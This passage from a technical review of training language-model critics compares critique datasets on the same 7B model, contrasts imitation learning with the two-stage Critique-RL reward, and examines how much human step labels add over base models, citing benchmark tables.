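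The training method matters too, so a developer who already has human labels can gain a lot by using them better. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that three 7B models trained on PRM800K scored 52.0, 58.3 and 65.0 on PRMBench, another test of finding errors in reasoning. The model with the highest score was also trained using error types.

### Comparing critique datasets on the same model

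*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, which introduced the MultiCritique dataset, compares four datasets by fine-tuning the same 7B model, InternLM2, on each of them. Finished critics start from different models, so comparing them doesn't show which has the best training data. The table shows two of the paper's measures. *CriticEval*'s quality score is GPT-4's rating of the written critiques, from 1 to 10. CriticBench's F1 score measures how well a model recognises correct and incorrect answers to reasoning problems.

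| Training data | Quality of critiques (*CriticEval*) | Recognising correct answers (CriticBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 24.7 |
| Auto-J | 3.56 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.42 | 58.7 |
| Feedback-Collection | 2.54 | 49.8 |
| MultiCritique | 5.71 | 75.2 |

Training on Auto-J's data greatly improved the model's verdicts but made its written critiques slightly worse. Training on Feedback-Collection's data also improved the verdicts but made the critiques much worse. A model can evidently learn to recognise wrong answers without learning to explain what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting and describing flaws in summaries. All four datasets would have seemed useful if only the verdicts had been tested.

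A dataset's size was a poor guide to its value. UltraFeedback is more than eight times as large as MultiCritique, which has 32,100 examples, and Feedback-Collection is more than three times as large. The benefit of adding MultiCritique data levelled off after about 12,000 examples. Critiques of good, mediocre and poor answers together worked better than critiques of any one group. This supports including good answers in a training set, even though annotators find less to say about them.

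Models wrote the critiques in all four datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how well human critiques would have worked. MultiCritique may also have had an advantage on *CriticEval*, because GPT-4 helped write its critiques, chose which points to keep, and then judged the trained model's output. *CriticEval* gives GPT-4 reference critiques to make its ratings more reliable, but GPT-4 also drafted those references, which people then revised. An equivalent experiment with DeFacto, Shepherd's paid critiques and HelpSteer3 would be more useful for deciding whether to pay for human critiques.

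### Imitation and reinforcement learning in new domains

Most of these critics were trained to imitate example critiques. Reinforcement learning rewards a critic for the effects of its critiques, so the critic might learn something more general than the wording of examples. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics. One model attempted a problem, a critic commented on the solution, and the first model tried again.

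The critic was first trained to imitate model-written critiques, then rewarded whenever the solver's revised answer was correct. This didn't teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the exact reward, it became either too cautious, leaving wrong answers alone, or too aggressive, leading the solver to change right answers to wrong ones.

*Critique-RL* therefore has two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it also receives a reward when the revision is correct:

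reward = (1 if the revision is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is correct)

The second stage also penalizes the critic for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows the percentage of the solver's revised answers that were correct. Both the solver and the critic are 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

| Test set | In the training domains? | No critic | Imitation | *Critique-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
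| MATH | Yes | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | Yes | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| SVAMP | No | 80.3 | 83.0 | 89.7 |
| TheoremQA | No | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 |

On average, the imitation-trained critic raised accuracy by 1.8 points on the three familiar sets and 1.9 on the two new ones. *Critique-RL* raised it by 9.0 points on the familiar sets and 5.7 on the new ones. Its gain was smaller on new problems but still about three times the imitation-trained critic's.

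The average combines two very different gains. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems much like those in GSM8K. It rose by only 2.0 points on TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, mostly at university level. So the critic transferred well to new problems of a familiar kind but helped little with harder ones. The solver's own limits may be partly responsible, because a correct critique doesn't help a model that can't do the mathematics.

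Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee better transfer. Xi and colleagues tested Retroformer, an earlier method, with a reward based only on the solver's results. It improved accuracy on the new sets by 2.2 points, barely more than imitation did, and on TheoremQA it did slightly worse than imitation. *Critique-RL*'s advantage seems to depend on rewarding correct verdicts directly. On MATH, its verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the imitation-trained critic and 68.0% for Retroformer.

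MultiCritique's results also depended on the quality of the reward. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning raised its critique quality score from 5.71 to 6.07 and its CriticBench score by half a point. The reward model learned from pairs of critiques, and the researchers kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique also led to better revisions. Without this filter, reinforcement learning lowered the quality score from 5.71 to 4.84.

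Critics that judge answers about images show a similar pattern. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained them on 113,000 examples and found that imitation alone may harm their ability to generalise. Reinforcement learning afterwards substantially improved their scores on tests of judging answers.

There is also evidence for imitation from outside critic training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the training data are suitable. Xi and colleagues used only 6,000 model-written critiques for imitation, so better examples might have narrowed the gap.

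Few of these comparisons use human critiques. The most relevant one that does is Li and colleagues' 2026 work on HelpSteer3, where training with rewards worked better than training to imitate the same human critiques. But it tested how well the models chose between answers. Neither this work nor *Critique-RL* shows how well critics trained on human critiques write critiques on unfamiliar subjects.

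### What human data add to the base model

A critic may do well in a new domain mainly because of its base model's existing knowledge of the subject, not its critique data. Measuring the data's effect requires comparing the trained critic with the same model before that training. *ProcessBench* makes this comparison for the human step labels in PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math scored 19.9 when prompted to find errors and 56.5 after training on those labels, and the gain was large even on Olympiad problems.

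That probably overestimates how much new knowledge the labels supplied. Qwen2.5-Math is designed to solve problems and may be bad at following instructions to criticise a solution. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 32.6 without training on PRM800K. The labels may have taught Qwen2.5-Math to use mathematical knowledge it already had. Training also changed the form of the task, since the trained model gives a verdict on each step while the prompted model has to write out its reasoning and name a step.

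The evidence on written critiques is more limited. CriticGPT did better than a similarly trained ChatGPT on natural bugs, which shows that its training data helped, but those data included contractors' rankings as well as their critiques. HelpSteer3's critic was hardly better than a prompted model when both worked with the same prompted editor. In both cases the base model could already write useful critiques, and training mainly changed which flaws the critiques covered and how often they were wrong.

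A better base model can matter more than training on critiques. In the MultiCritique tests, the general-purpose Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 5.04 for critique quality, while Auto-J, a specialised critic with 13 billion parameters but an older base model, scored 4.21. Specialised training could still beat a general model of about the same size, since MultiCritique's own 7B critic scored 6.07. But prompted models with about ten times as many parameters scored higher still, at 7.05 for Llama 3 and 7.83 for Qwen2.

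The difference was even larger in mathematics. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 87.9 on *ProcessBench* without special training as a critic, compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K model. Its score also fell far less on the hardest problems. These results date from December 2024, and o1-mini is now well behind the best models, so prompted frontier models have very likely extended their lead over small critics trained on the older human datasets.

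Training a critic can still be useful when the base model is strong. OpenAI trained its Codex reviewer specifically to reduce false alarms, although general-purpose models could already review code. A small trained model also needs much less compute, because it can score every step of a solution without writing a long analysis. This matters when a developer has to check millions of answers during training, provided the answers resemble those the small model learned from.
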